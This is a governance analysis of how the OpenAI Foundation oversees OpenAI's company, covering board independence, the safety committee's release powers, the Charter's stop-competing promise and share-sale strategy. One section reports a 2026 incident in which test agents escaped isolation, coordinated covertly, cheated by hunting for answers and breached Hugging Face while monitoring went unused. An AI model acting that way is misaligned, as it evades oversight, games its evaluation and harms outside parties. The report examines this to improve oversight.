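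Anthropic's trustees choose company directors without joining the board themselves. They hold no shares in Anthropic, serve one-year terms, and elect their own successors. The trust's special shares give it no income and no part of any rise in value, so the trust loses no money if a decision halves Anthropic's share price. This avoids a conflict that would remain at OpenAI even if all eleven of the Foundation's directors left the company's board, because they would still run a charity whose budget depends on the company's shares.

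The trust is weaker than the Foundation in another respect, because a large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. At OpenAI, only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares, and it must warn the attorneys general first. The Foundation's power is therefore better protected than the trust's, although Anthropic's design better protects the independence of the people who use that power. Christiano has experience of both designs, having been one of the trust's first trustees until he joined the US AI Safety Institute in 2024.

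In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, the legal scholar Weiss doubts that either design achieves much. He argues that outsiders whose job is to protect the public often lack the tools or influence to restrain insiders who want profits, whatever the formal structure. The best evidence for his view comes from November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had complete legal control of the business, dismissed Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Separate directors are therefore not enough, because they also need information, advisers and staff that do not depend on the people they may have to overrule.

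### A procedure for separating the boards

The Foundation's directors could take most of these steps without any change in the law.

1. Increase the number of separate directors, preferably by moving dual directors off the company's board. If four of the nine gave up their company seats, six of the Foundation's eleven directors would serve it alone. To reach a majority only by recruiting, the Foundation would need eight new people. The company could fill its vacant seats with directors who sit only there. Five dual directors would remain, which is plenty for coordination. This step has failed if the Foundation stays at two separate directors and goes on appointing dual directors whenever the company needs their skills, as it did in July 2026.

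2. Give the Foundation its own lawyers, whom its separate directors choose and can dismiss. OpenAI has not said whether the Foundation's board has separate counsel. A deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, part of the for-profit business, signed the California memorandum on the charity's behalf. A signature does not tell us who advised the board, but a charity that may one day have to enforce that agreement against the company should not rely on the company's lawyers to do it. A warning sign would be one law firm, or one in-house team, advising both sides on a share issue or on the contract that gives the SSC its powers.

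3. Appoint a chief executive from outside the company, and hire staff for oversight as well as for grants. The Foundation began looking for an executive director, its title for the post, in March 2026, and had announced nobody by 1 October, when the OpenAI Foundation's latest news was about grants and programmes. Its finance chief came from outside, but its director of operations was an early OpenAI employee, one of OpenAI's co-founders leads AI resilience, and a former OpenAI policy executive leads the civil society programme. In August the OpenAI Foundation described its team as still small and advertised more than 20 jobs. The ones it singled out were in grantmaking and operations. Money is not the obstacle, because the California memorandum obliges the company to supply reasonable staff and services free of charge, and gives the Foundation's board the last word if the two disagree about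 what is reasonable. If a new chief executive has authority over grants but none over supervising the company, half of the Foundation's work will still have nobody in charge of it.

4. Write recusal rules that say who leaves the room, for which decisions, and who decides in a doubtful case. The list should include every consent the company needs from the Foundation, the removal of company directors, and disputes over staff and services. Vélez and Vince should also stay out of decisions that particularly affect their own banks' contracts. Christiano's other job offers a model of clarity: as an adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, he will recuse himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all evaluations of AI models. At the Foundation, a rule that strict would remove nine directors from many votes, so the board should delegate those votes in advance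 to a committee of separate directors. With only two available, the committee would deadlock whenever they disagreed, which is another reason to start with the first step. If a year of share issues and preparation for a listing produces no recorded recusals, the rules are not working.

5. Keep directors' pay unconnected to the share price. The California memorandum does not repeat OpenAI's 2019 limits on directors' financial stakes. Listed American companies usually pay their directors partly in shares, and if OpenAI's company follows the custom, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors could acquire a personal interest in the price. Cash fees would avoid this. The two separate directors should also disclose any shares they hold, particularly since Christiano worked at OpenAI when it began giving employees a claim on profits. When the company lists, it will have to publish what it pays its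 directors and how many of its shares they own, and anyone will be able to check.

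## Using the charity's control over the company's safety decisions

The California Attorney General's memorandum gives the Foundation five ways to check or overrule the company. In practice, each depends on someone raising the matter and on the Foundation knowing enough to judge it.

| Power | Who starts it | What the Foundation needs to know | What OpenAI has not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint and remove the company's directors | The Foundation's board | How each director has handled the mission and safety | Which directors count as independent, and by what test |
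| Consent to six kinds of corporate change | The company, by asking | The full terms, and their effect on control | Whether the company has ever asked |
| Rule that the company's directors consider only the mission on safety and security (the mission-only rule) | Nobody; it applies whenever such an issue comes before them | That the issue is one of safety or security | How directors decide which issues count |
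| SSC's approval right and power to require safeguards or halt a release | The company's leaders, by briefing the SSC, or the SSC itself | Test results, incidents and disagreements among staff | The 2024 board resolution behind the SSC's authority, and its contract with the company |
| Free use of company staff, research and models | The Foundation, by asking | What it wants to check, and who could check it | The services agreement, and what the company has supplied |

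### Consent rights and the approval right

The consent rights protect the Foundation's position in the company more than they limit what the company does. Besides the mission, asset sales and voting shares, they cover changes to the company's governance guidelines, new Class N shares, and charter or bylaw changes that would particularly hurt the holder of those shares. The company may issue Class B shares to pay for acquisitions without consent. The rights don't cover training or releasing a model, signing a military contract or choosing a chief executive, so the company could take large risks with its technology without needing any of these consents.

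The Foundation's power over directors is broader but slower to use. The company's board hires and dismisses the chief executive, so if the Foundation lost confidence in Altman, it would have to persuade the board to dismiss him or replace enough of its members.

For most safety decisions, the Foundation therefore depends on the SSC. In May 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced the committee with Taylor as its leader and Altman as a member. It could only make recommendations to the full board. By September 2024, Altman had left the committee and Kolter chaired it. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the board that month gave the SSC authority, alongside the full board, to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. The memorandum preserves this authority and adds that the SSC can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

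The memorandum also promises a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This could mean that the company needs the SSC's approval before it releases a model, or only that the SSC can block a release. The right is supposed to be "consistent with current practice", and the practice at the time looks more like a right to object. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its April 2025 policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and the SSC oversees those decisions. Сизов describes the SSC as having the final say on releases, but a right to object would also give it the final say if it used that right. The difference matters when the committee is busy, divided or badly informed, because if it doesn't reach a decision, the company can release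 the model unless it needs the SSC's approval.

The Foundation could make the SSC better informed by using its right to company resources, which covers employees and advanced research, models and tools. The SSC could in principle borrow twenty engineers to repeat the company's most important tests. Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The people who work on safety at OpenAI, about 200 in all, answer to the company's managers. That figure comes from Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change of form, as reported by Lopatto and Field (2026).

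Taylor testified at the same trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". It makes sense for the company to do the safety research, but somebody at the charity still has to check it. Borrowed engineers would help with access and technical knowledge, but they would be checking their colleagues' work and would later return to the same managers. This is another reason for the Foundation to hire its own oversight staff.

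### What counts as safety and security

The mission-only rule and the SSC's approval right both apply to "safety and security", a term the memorandum does not define. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the company's founding document does not define it either.

Kolter interprets the phrase broadly. He said in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) that the SSC's work was not only about threats to humanity's existence. He mentioned AI that helps people make bioweapons or carry out cyberattacks, theft of the numerical values that make up a model, agents that leak data by accident, and the effects of chatbots on people's mental health. This is encouraging, but an interview does not bind the company or the next chair.

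Some decisions are hard to classify. Suppose engineers find a design that makes a model 20% cheaper to run but its reasoning harder for people to read. The company's directors may weigh the savings against the mission if they treat this as an engineering question, but they must ignore the savings if they treat it as a safety question. The classification could therefore decide the outcome before anyone has discussed the design, and OpenAI has not disclosed who makes that classification. The same problem arises with the testing budget and with the company's Pentagon contract. Not For Private Gain asks whether the SSC reviewed that contract.

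The company has a reason to prefer a narrow definition. Almost everything an AI company does has some effect on safety, so a very broad definition would leave little room for shareholders' interests and restore much of the control the charity had before the restructuring. A sensible compromise would be to publish a list that includes releases, large training runs, internal use of the most capable models, monitoring, serious incidents and the safety budget, and to let the SSC decide doubtful cases.

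Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who campaigned against the restructuring, told Obsolete that the mission-only rule and the SSC's powers were its two "silver linings".

The rule is weaker than that praise suggests. It applies to directors, but engineers and managers make most safety decisions. It also lets directors use the mission to justify an early release. A director could hope for a richer Foundation, or sincerely believe that the mission is better served if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful competitors. That argument is sometimes right, but it nearly always favors shareholders. Nobody can tell whether directors followed the rule unless the minutes record why they voted as they did.

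### Two formal requests for delay

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the SSC had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026 he had to answer under oath. He said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" (Field and Lopatto, 2026). Not For Private Gain quotes more of the transcript, in which Kolter said that on many other occasions the SSC had asked for information before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said the company had not pushed back.

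This is good evidence that the SSC has power in practice, not just on paper, but weaker evidence of how much the SSC changes. Kolter's published remarks leave out which models the SSC delayed, for how long, and what the company fixed in the meantime. If the company has never pushed back, it may accept the SSC's authority, or the SSC may never have asked for a major sacrifice. The informal delays may be more revealing than the formal ones, because they suggest that the company held models back while the SSC still had questions.

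Some months after each request, OpenAI could publish the length of the delay and the type of concern without helping anyone misuse a model. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, outsiders can't yet say much about the committee he has joined.

### The Hugging Face incident

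In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing its models' ability to attack software, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Agents that were supposed to work separately, without internet access, found ways to exchange messages and get online. They then searched other organizations' computers for the answers to their test, and took credentials and some private data from Hugging Face.

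Roughly 1,200 agents found the shared channel and about 700 took part in the attack, according to Not For Private Gain. The timeline below combines its review with OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the company knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents | No known awareness yet |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission | One internal team sees this and some of the messages |
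| 27 June | Suspicious activity continues | Responders link it to the test, and advise that stopping the test is not required |
| 4–8 July | The activity crashes an internal service; the company repairs it and resumes testing | The leaders handling the response do not know about the message board or grasp what the messages mean |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | The company does not notice |
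| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack | The company has not yet connected it to its own models |
| 19–21 July | A security alert leads the company to the agents | It makes the connection on 20 July and discloses it the next day |

More than six weeks passed between the first sighting and the attack. OpenAI accepts that some early signs should have triggered a faster response. It had software that could monitor the models' written reasoning for trouble, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version it had by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

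On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the SSC would oversee the review, and that the company was regularly briefing it on new controls and their impact. It is not known whether the SSC heard anything before then. The team that saw the messages in May did not get the news to the people who led the response in July, so it seems unlikely to have reached a committee of part-time directors.

The model that caused most of the damage was a research prototype that the company never meant to release. A committee that mainly reviewed releases would have had no occasion to look at it. The SSC's authority also covers model development, so it could have asked for reports on internal tests, but the memorandum mentions halting only releases. The company's other rules also differ in how fully they cover internal use. The *Preparedness Framework* covers it, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*,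 which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, does so only in some cases.

Not For Private Gain argues that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. OpenAI replies, in effect, that it had tested the barriers and that the agents got through by finding flaws nobody knew about. Blaming the incident on OpenAI's unusual structure would also be unfair, since models from Anthropic and Meta have entered outsiders' systems during tests too. The failure that matters most for the Foundation is that employees noticed a warning, but nobody with the authority to stop the tests understood it.

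Outsiders quickly pressed OpenAI for an explanation. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dodged journalists' questions in July. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation of the models' behavior. OpenAI's summary describes the agents' conversations in detail but does not mention the SSC.

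The company also paused some training of the models it meant to release, which it said caused significant cost and delays. This counts in its favor, though OpenAI has not disclosed whether the SSC asked for the pause or only heard about it. Its new procedures set out who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. No board committee can work that fast, so the SSC's job is to approve such rules in advance, get automatic notice whenever staff use them, and require its own agreement before activity restarts in a serious case.

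In early September OpenAI released Astra, a model that it had judged might have critical cyber capability, the highest level in its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model reached that level. It had announced new safeguards but had not yet updated the framework when Not For Private Gain wrote its review. The SSC presumably allowed the release, in what was probably one of its most important decisions so far. It may have had good reasons, but the public has not seen them.

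### Three dismissals and what overseers hear

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

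The researchers disputed this in a letter to the SSC and two advisory groups. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni each give a different explanation. Korbak was the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and says he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable. He says he had discussed this work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked for the access to be removed, accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking a story about Astra's design to the press.

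Outsiders can't settle who is right without the investigation's evidence. OpenAI has a legitimate reason for secrecy, because careless handling of its research could help competitors or criminals. The SSC also needs trustworthy staff, because people will tell it less if they expect leaks. But the dismissals could do harm even if OpenAI is right about all three. If employees don't know which conversations with outside experts are allowed, some will avoid them all, and some may also hesitate to take bad news to a director. The SSC has no known staff of its own, so it can't easily get that information another way.

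The SSC could ask lawyers who do not work for the company to review the three cases and report to it privately. It could also tell every employee in writing how to reach its members directly, and that doing so will never break a confidentiality rule. Balesni's account suggests that some researchers could already reach directors, but if access depends on knowing the right people, others will not have it.

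The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR, but so far it has not. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that METR and three other groups would begin independent assessments inside the company, under protocols that cover publication, disputes and talks with employees. These groups could give the SSC much of the technical help it lacks, especially if they can send it findings unedited by the company's managers.

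### One release, from notice to vote

Suppose the company plans to release a model on 30 March. The dates and details are invented, but the main steps follow OpenAI's published process.

On 1 March the company's leaders tell the SSC about the upcoming model. OpenAI promised to brief the committee on safety evaluations for "major" releases, so someone at the company has to decide that this one is major. If the company treats it as a minor update, or uses it only internally, the SSC may never hear of it. A monthly list of every model in training or internal use would make such omissions easier to catch.

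By 15 March the safety teams have finished their tests and the Safety Advisory Group has recommended five safeguards. The company's leaders accept four and reject the fifth because it would make the product slow. The SSC needs the advisory group's own paper, including any dissent. If it sees only the leaders' summary, it may approve the plan without learning that the group recommended a fifth safeguard.

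On 20 March the members receive several hundred pages. Kolter runs a university department, D'Angelo runs a company, and Christiano advises the government. If each of the five members reads for eight hours, the committee will have read for 40 hours in total, while the 200 or so people who work on safety put in about 8,000 hours a week. The members can't repeat the tests and will have to choose a few results to question.

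On 22 March one member asks whether the model behaves differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. A proper answer would take two weeks. Judging by Kolter's testimony, questions like this account for many of the delays the SSC has caused. They are easy to discourage at this stage because the company has already promised customers a date and reserved computers for the launch. If the briefing had come in January, the same question would have caused almost no disruption.

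The committee votes on 28 March. Christiano joined four existing members, and if none of them has left, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are dual directors and make up three of the five votes. OpenAI has not published the voting rule. If a halt takes a simple majority, Kolter and Christiano need at least one of the other three, who will already have heard the launch plans as members of the company's board.

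The most likely result is approval with a condition, such as a better filter within 30 days. Somebody then has to check on 27 April that the filter works. If nobody on the Foundation's side has that task, the company will be reporting on its own compliance.

### Why the right to dismiss may fail

If the company ignored the SSC, the Foundation's last resort would be to replace the company's directors, who could then replace its chief executive. The closest precedent, the board's failed dismissal of Altman in November 2023, is discouraging. The board said he had not been consistently candid with it, and nobody seriously doubted its legal right to dismiss him. But Microsoft offered to hire him and any staff who followed, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed the letter threatening to leave. When he returned, most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

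Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, testified in Musk's lawsuit that choosing and judging the chief executive is one of a charity board's most important duties. Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk's lawyer asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released a model without a safety review and misled others about whether it needed one. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct. His opinion rested on assumed facts, and the judge later dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. But even a board with excellent reasons for firing its chief executive could have met the same revolt.

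Weiss told Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2025), in *Page Hedley and Gad Weiss on OpenAI's Latest Corporate Governance Pivot*, that investors and Altman will always have some control over OpenAI, however it allocates board seats, because the company depends on the investors' money and on Altman. An AI company's value lies largely in its employees, who can resign. When the board dismissed Altman in 2023, a rich partner was ready to hire them, and many of them owned stakes whose value depended on the company's survival. The board could not make them work for his successor, and it had told them very little about why they should.

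The Foundation now has more to lose from such a revolt. At the end-of-2025 price, its equity would fall by about $42 billion if a mass departure cut the company's value by 30%.

But employees do not always side with management against caution. Korbak and colleagues mention the petition *Pacing the Frontier*, which 394 OpenAI employees signed and which popularized the idea of "pacing" AI development. Employees who might quit if a popular chief executive were dismissed might also quit over a reckless release. The Foundation's position would be stronger if it had a successor ready, reasons it could publish at once, and directors whom the senior researchers already knew and trusted.

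Smaller powers are also easier to use. A three-month delay only requires employees and investors to wait, while a dismissal may force them to choose between the board and their leader. The SSC's power over releases is therefore probably more useful in practice than the Foundation's seemingly greater power over directors. The power over releases works best if the SSC uses it often enough that a delay seems routine.

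### The promise to stop competing

In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. The promise is meant to prevent a race in which each developer neglects safety for fear of coming second. Hedley explained to Frazier and colleagues that it follows from OpenAI's mission, which OpenAI could fulfil even if someone else built AGI.

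The restructuring agreements require the company to publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission. The agreements do not specify who decides when the Charter's promise to stop competing and assist another project takes effect, or which competitors would qualify. Not For Private Gain found the promise still on OpenAI's website in September 2026, with little public indication of how OpenAI now regards it. The company's directors may consider only the mission if the decision counts as a safety issue. Otherwise, they may weigh shareholders' returns, which would almost always favor continuing to compete.

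Keeping the promise could cost the Foundation most of its wealth. Suppose the company stopped competing and lost 80% of its value. At the end-of-2025 figures, the Foundation's equity would fall from $140.2 billion to about $28 billion, and its $26.8 billion in share rights would probably become almost worthless, for a total loss close to $139 billion. The company might recover some of that loss by negotiating payment for its help, or a stake in the other project, but it would be negotiating after publicly promising to stop.

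The promise may already be relevant. Altman said in August 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year, according to Not For Private Gain. Christiano cites an OpenAI prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. If competitors are only slightly behind, several may be inside the Charter's two-year window. A close race also makes the promise harder to apply, because the promise describes one project pulling ahead, and OpenAI can always reply that no competitor is clearly first or careful enough.

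Christiano estimates the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at about 4% in the next year and 15% over three years, though he stresses that these figures are subjective. A director who accepted anything like them would want to know in advance what evidence would trigger the promise. The Foundation's board could ask the SSC to write down the conditions, name the projects that might meet them, and review the list twice a year. Agreeing on the conditions is much easier before anyone knows which competitor will benefit.

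### What a stock market listing would change

A stock market listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. The Class N shares are separate from the ordinary shares that investors would buy, and the mission-only rule is in the company's charter. The listing may not need the Foundation's consent if the new shares carry no vote on directors. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights would survive a listing. The SSC's rights look more vulnerable because they rest partly on a contract that the company and the Foundation can amend. The memorandum requires them to send material amendments promptly to California's attorney general, and the Foundation must give advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority.

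A stock market listing would increase the pressure on the people who use these powers. Investors' reaction to a delayed release would show in the share price within minutes. SSC members would often know about delays before investors did, so securities law would give them another reason to stay silent. More shareholders could also go to court. Under Delaware law, investors normally need 2% of a PBC's shares to sue to enforce its duty to balance profit and purpose, and 2% of OpenAI would be worth $25 billion at its latest reported valuation. Once a company is listed, $2 million of shares is enough. The mission-only rule would help directors defend a safety decision against such a suit, but only if the decision was clearly about safety or security.

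Investors will therefore want to know what the phrase means, which may help the public. Aguilar and Bracy, whose coalition has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to require full disclosure of OpenAI's governance risks, argue that buyers need to understand how a charity could put its mission ahead of the share price. American companies usually have to file their most important contracts when they list their shares. If the SSC's contract is among them, outsiders may learn whether the committee has a right to approve or only to object. But underwriters may ask for a narrower definition of safety before outsiders see the current one, so the Foundation should publish the contract before the company negotiates the listing terms.

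## Deciding how much of the company to keep

The Foundation's directors can keep control of the company without keeping nearly all of the charity's wealth in it, because control comes from the Class N shares, while the wealth is in ordinary shares and the warrant. Tax law does not force them to sell, since Aprill concludes that the Foundation is a public charity, and public charities are exempt from the limit on business holdings. But the shares pay no dividend, so the Foundation can't fund a laboratory just by holding them. Taylor wrote that the restructuring gave the charity "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", which in practice means selling shares, borrowing against them or giving them away.

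### Selling the shares and keeping control

Aguilar and Bracy warn investors that the Foundation could sell its whole equity stake and still control the company's board. The charter provisions quoted in the California Attorney General's memorandum largely support this. The memorandum mentions no minimum holding of ordinary shares, and a sale of them is not among the events that require advance notice to the state. Donovan (2025), in *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, reports that the charter authorises 17,870,000,001 shares of common stock. The final 1 in that figure is probably the single Class N share.

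Selling would still weaken the Foundation's control in one respect. Not For Private Gain points out that the Foundation's ordinary shares make it harder for investors to remove directors by a two-thirds vote. While the Foundation holds 26%, investors need about 90% of the other shares to do so. They would need 74% if it kept 10%, and 67% if it kept none. Investors could then more easily punish directors for siding with the charity. Before selling much, the Foundation could ask for a charter amendment to prevent this.

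Investors may also dislike a controller that owns little of the company. In *Extreme Governance*, Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010) found that American companies with two classes of shares were worth more when insiders were entitled to more of the profits, and less when insiders had more of the votes. The usual explanation is that insiders with many votes and few shares can enrich themselves at other owners' expense. The law forbids a charity's directors from doing that, so the loss of value might be smaller at OpenAI. Investors could still fear a controller that loses nothing when it halts a release, although that is an advantage for the public.

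### What a fall in the share price would cost

A 10% fall in the share price would have taken about $14 billion off the Foundation's $140.2 billion of equity at the end of 2025. Falls of that size are common among technology companies. Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, lost 17% of its value in one day in January 2025.

OpenAI's valuation also depends heavily on future growth. At the $1.25 trillion reported in November 2026, investors were paying about 25 times annualized revenue of roughly $50 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) links to the outlet's report that this revenue had not grown in two months and that the quarter was running nearly 20% below internal projections. This shows how a charity with a single asset can lose billions for reasons unrelated to its own work, though one weak quarter is not enough to conclude that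 the shares are overpriced.

The table gives the combined value of the Foundation's equity and the proceeds of any sale under three policies. It assumes that the Foundation sold at the end-of-2025 price and that the proceeds did not change in value afterward.

| Policy | Share price falls 80% | Price stays the same | Price rises fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | $28 billion | $140 billion | $701 billion |
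| Sell half | $84 billion | $140 billion | $421 billion |
| Sell nine tenths | $129 billion | $140 billion | $196 billion |

A private investor who thought the fivefold rise likely enough would keep everything. A charity has more reason to sell, because it presumably makes its best grants first. With $84 billion instead of $28 billion, it could pay for whole research programmes that would otherwise not exist, but a foundation with $421 billion would already struggle to spend it well.

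One respectable argument for keeping the shares is what the economist Brigitte Roth Tran calls mission hedging. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2019), she argues that a charity may do well to invest in the firms whose harm it is trying to offset, since those firms will be most profitable when its grants are most needed. If AI puts millions of people out of work, OpenAI's shares may be worth a great deal just when the Foundation needs money to help them. But the hedge fails if the harm comes from OpenAI itself. An accident with one of its models could create an urgent need for grants and ruin the share price at the same time. Shares in a mix of AI developers, chipmakers and power companies would hedge against the general risk without depending on one firm, and the Foundation does not supervise the safety of those other firms.

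Selling shares also reduces the Foundation's conflict of interest when it makes safety decisions. If it had sold nine tenths of its ordinary shares, a delay that cut the share price by 10% would cost it $1.4 billion instead of $14 billion. The directors are not allowed to consider that loss in a safety decision, but the rule is easier to follow when the loss is smaller.

### Dilution and the government's 5%

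New shares reduce the Foundation's percentage even if it sells nothing. The Foundation started with 26 out of every 100 shares. If the company issues ten more to other people, the Foundation has 26 out of 110, or about 23.6%.

Selling new shares reduces the Foundation's percentage of the company but need not make the Foundation poorer. Suppose the company is worth $500 billion, the Foundation's 26% stake is worth $130 billion, and the company sells new shares for $50 billion at a fair price. The company is then worth $550 billion, including the cash, and the Foundation's stake falls to 23.6% but is still worth $130 billion. The Foundation loses money if the company sells shares for less than they are worth or wastes the cash. Not For Private Gain calculates that if all of the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March 2026 came from selling new shares, the Foundation's stake fell to 22.3%, worth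 about $190 billion. If all the money from the November round also came from selling new shares, the stake would be about 22.1%, or $276 billion at the latest reported valuation. Shares issued to employees would reduce the percentage further.

Unlike selling shares, giving them away brings in no cash to make up for holding a smaller percentage. OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake. It has not said whether its own contribution would come from new shares or from existing holders, possibly including the Foundation.

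At the end-of-2025 price, 5% of the company was worth about $27 billion. If the company issued new shares to give the government that 5%, every owner's stake would shrink by a twentieth. The Foundation would lose about $7 billion, and Microsoft, employees and other investors would lose the other $20 billion. If the Foundation supplied all the shares instead, its stake would drop from 26% to 21%, and it would lose the full $27 billion.

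Not For Private Gain objects that the second arrangement would also favor OpenAI over its competitors, because their investors would presumably be diluted. The legal problem looks just as serious. A charity may give money to a government for public purposes, but here the Foundation would be covering a cost that would otherwise fall mostly on private investors, and their $20 billion saving looks like a private benefit. The Foundation would also be giving one country assets meant for all of humanity. Its directors should refuse to contribute more than its proportional share, and they should get that commitment in writing before the company negotiates. If the government also wanted a vote on directors, the company would need the Foundation's consent.

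### How the warrant rewards extreme success

OpenAI describes the warrant as a right to buy shares at a set price. It requires the share price to rise tenfold over 15 years, or 16.6% a year. If the only new shares since October 2025 were those sold in the March and November rounds, the share price has already slightly more than doubled and would have to grow by about 12% a year until 2040. That is ambitious for a company of this size but no longer far-fetched.

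OpenAI has not published the number of shares, the set price or the formula that connects them. The Information reported in 2025, citing a person involved in the restructuring talks, that the Foundation could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars if the company reached $5 trillion, which is almost exactly the tenfold mark. If the report is right, the payoff may jump from nothing to an enormous sum at the threshold, and a board that saw the share price just below it in 2039 would be strongly tempted to push the price over.

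Even a smoother formula would reward risk. Suppose the warrant pays the Foundation 5% of the company's value above $5 trillion, and the company can follow one of two strategies. The careful strategy makes it worth $4 trillion in 2040 for certain. The reckless one gives it an even chance of being worth $8 trillion or nothing. The Foundation's 26% stake has the same expected value under both, $1.04 trillion, so a shareholder without a warrant would expect no gain from the reckless strategy, and most would choose the careful one because they dislike risk. The warrant pays nothing under the careful strategy but has an even chance of paying $150 billion under the reckless one, which adds $75 billion to the reckless strategy's expected value for the Foundation.

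Not For Private Gain warns that the tenfold trigger gives the Foundation a reason to favor speed over caution, which could bias the SSC when it reviews a release. For a single release, this concern seems overstated. A three-month delay in 2027 would hardly affect the share price in 2040 unless competitors used those months to take a permanent lead. The warrant matters more for decisions about the company's long-term direction, such as whether to honor the Charter's promise to stop competing, because a company that stops competing will almost certainly not be worth more than $5 trillion.

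The Foundation could remove this incentive by exchanging the warrant for a fixed number of ordinary shares, which it could then sell. Based on the filing's estimate, it would receive $26.8 billion of stock. It should first get a valuation from advisers who do not work for the company, since the company would be on the other side of the deal and most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

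### Ford, Packard and Hershey

Older foundations have tried both keeping and selling. Henry and Edsel Ford left the Ford Foundation almost 90% of the Ford Motor Company in nonvoting shares, and their family kept the voting shares. The New York Stock Exchange would not list nonvoting shares, so the family had to agree that the foundation's shares would gain votes when it sold them. In January 1956 the foundation sold 10.2 million shares to the public at $64.50 each, about a fifth of the company. It raised more than $650 million in what was then the largest share offering in history. The foundation sold the rest in stages and had none left by 1974.

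The Ford Foundation's example shows that a charity can sell a dominant stake in a very large company without wrecking the company or its share price, though the sale took 18 years. Diversification doesn't protect a charity from a general market fall. The foundation finished selling during the severe stock market fall of 1973 and 1974, which hurt its other investments too.

The David and Lucile Packard Foundation kept most of its wealth in shares of Hewlett-Packard, the computer maker that David Packard co-founded, and Agilent, which Hewlett-Packard had spun off. Its assets fell from about $13 billion at the end of 1999 to less than $5 billion three years later, as technology shares collapsed. The foundation cut its annual grants by about two thirds and laid off much of its staff.

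During this decline, the Packard Foundation had to decide how to vote on a merger. Hewlett-Packard announced in September 2001 that it would buy its competitor Compaq, and Hewlett-Packard's share price fell by almost a fifth that day. The foundation, which owned about 10% of the company, hired the consultants Booz Allen & Hamilton to study the deal and decided to vote against it. The merger passed in March 2002 with 51.4% of the votes. A charity that existed to fund conservation, science and children's health had spent months analyzing the computer industry and still could not protect its main asset. It bore the risk of a concentrated holding but did not control the company. The OpenAI Foundation could have control with much less risk, an option neither Packard nor Ford had.

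The trust behind the Milton Hershey School couldn't choose how much of Hershey to keep. In 2002 it had about 31% of the company's shares and 77% of the votes. More than half of its wealth was in the company, and the trustees wanted to diversify. Because the same shares carried both their votes and their money, they tried to sell the whole company, and Wrigley, the chewing gum maker, offered about $12.5 billion. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, went to court to stop them. He argued that a sale could devastate the town of Hershey, where the company employed about 6,200 people. The court issued an injunction, and the trustees gave up.

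*Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) used an event study to estimate the cost of blocking the sale. This method compares a share's movement around a piece of news with what the wider market would predict. Hershey's shares rose by over 25% more than expected when the trust announced the sale, and fell by nearly 12% more than expected after it abandoned the plan. Jones quotes the paper's summary that blocking the sale "destroyed roughly $2.7 billion in shareholder wealth". Klick and Sitkoff put the trust's loss at roughly $850 million, close to its 31% share of the total.

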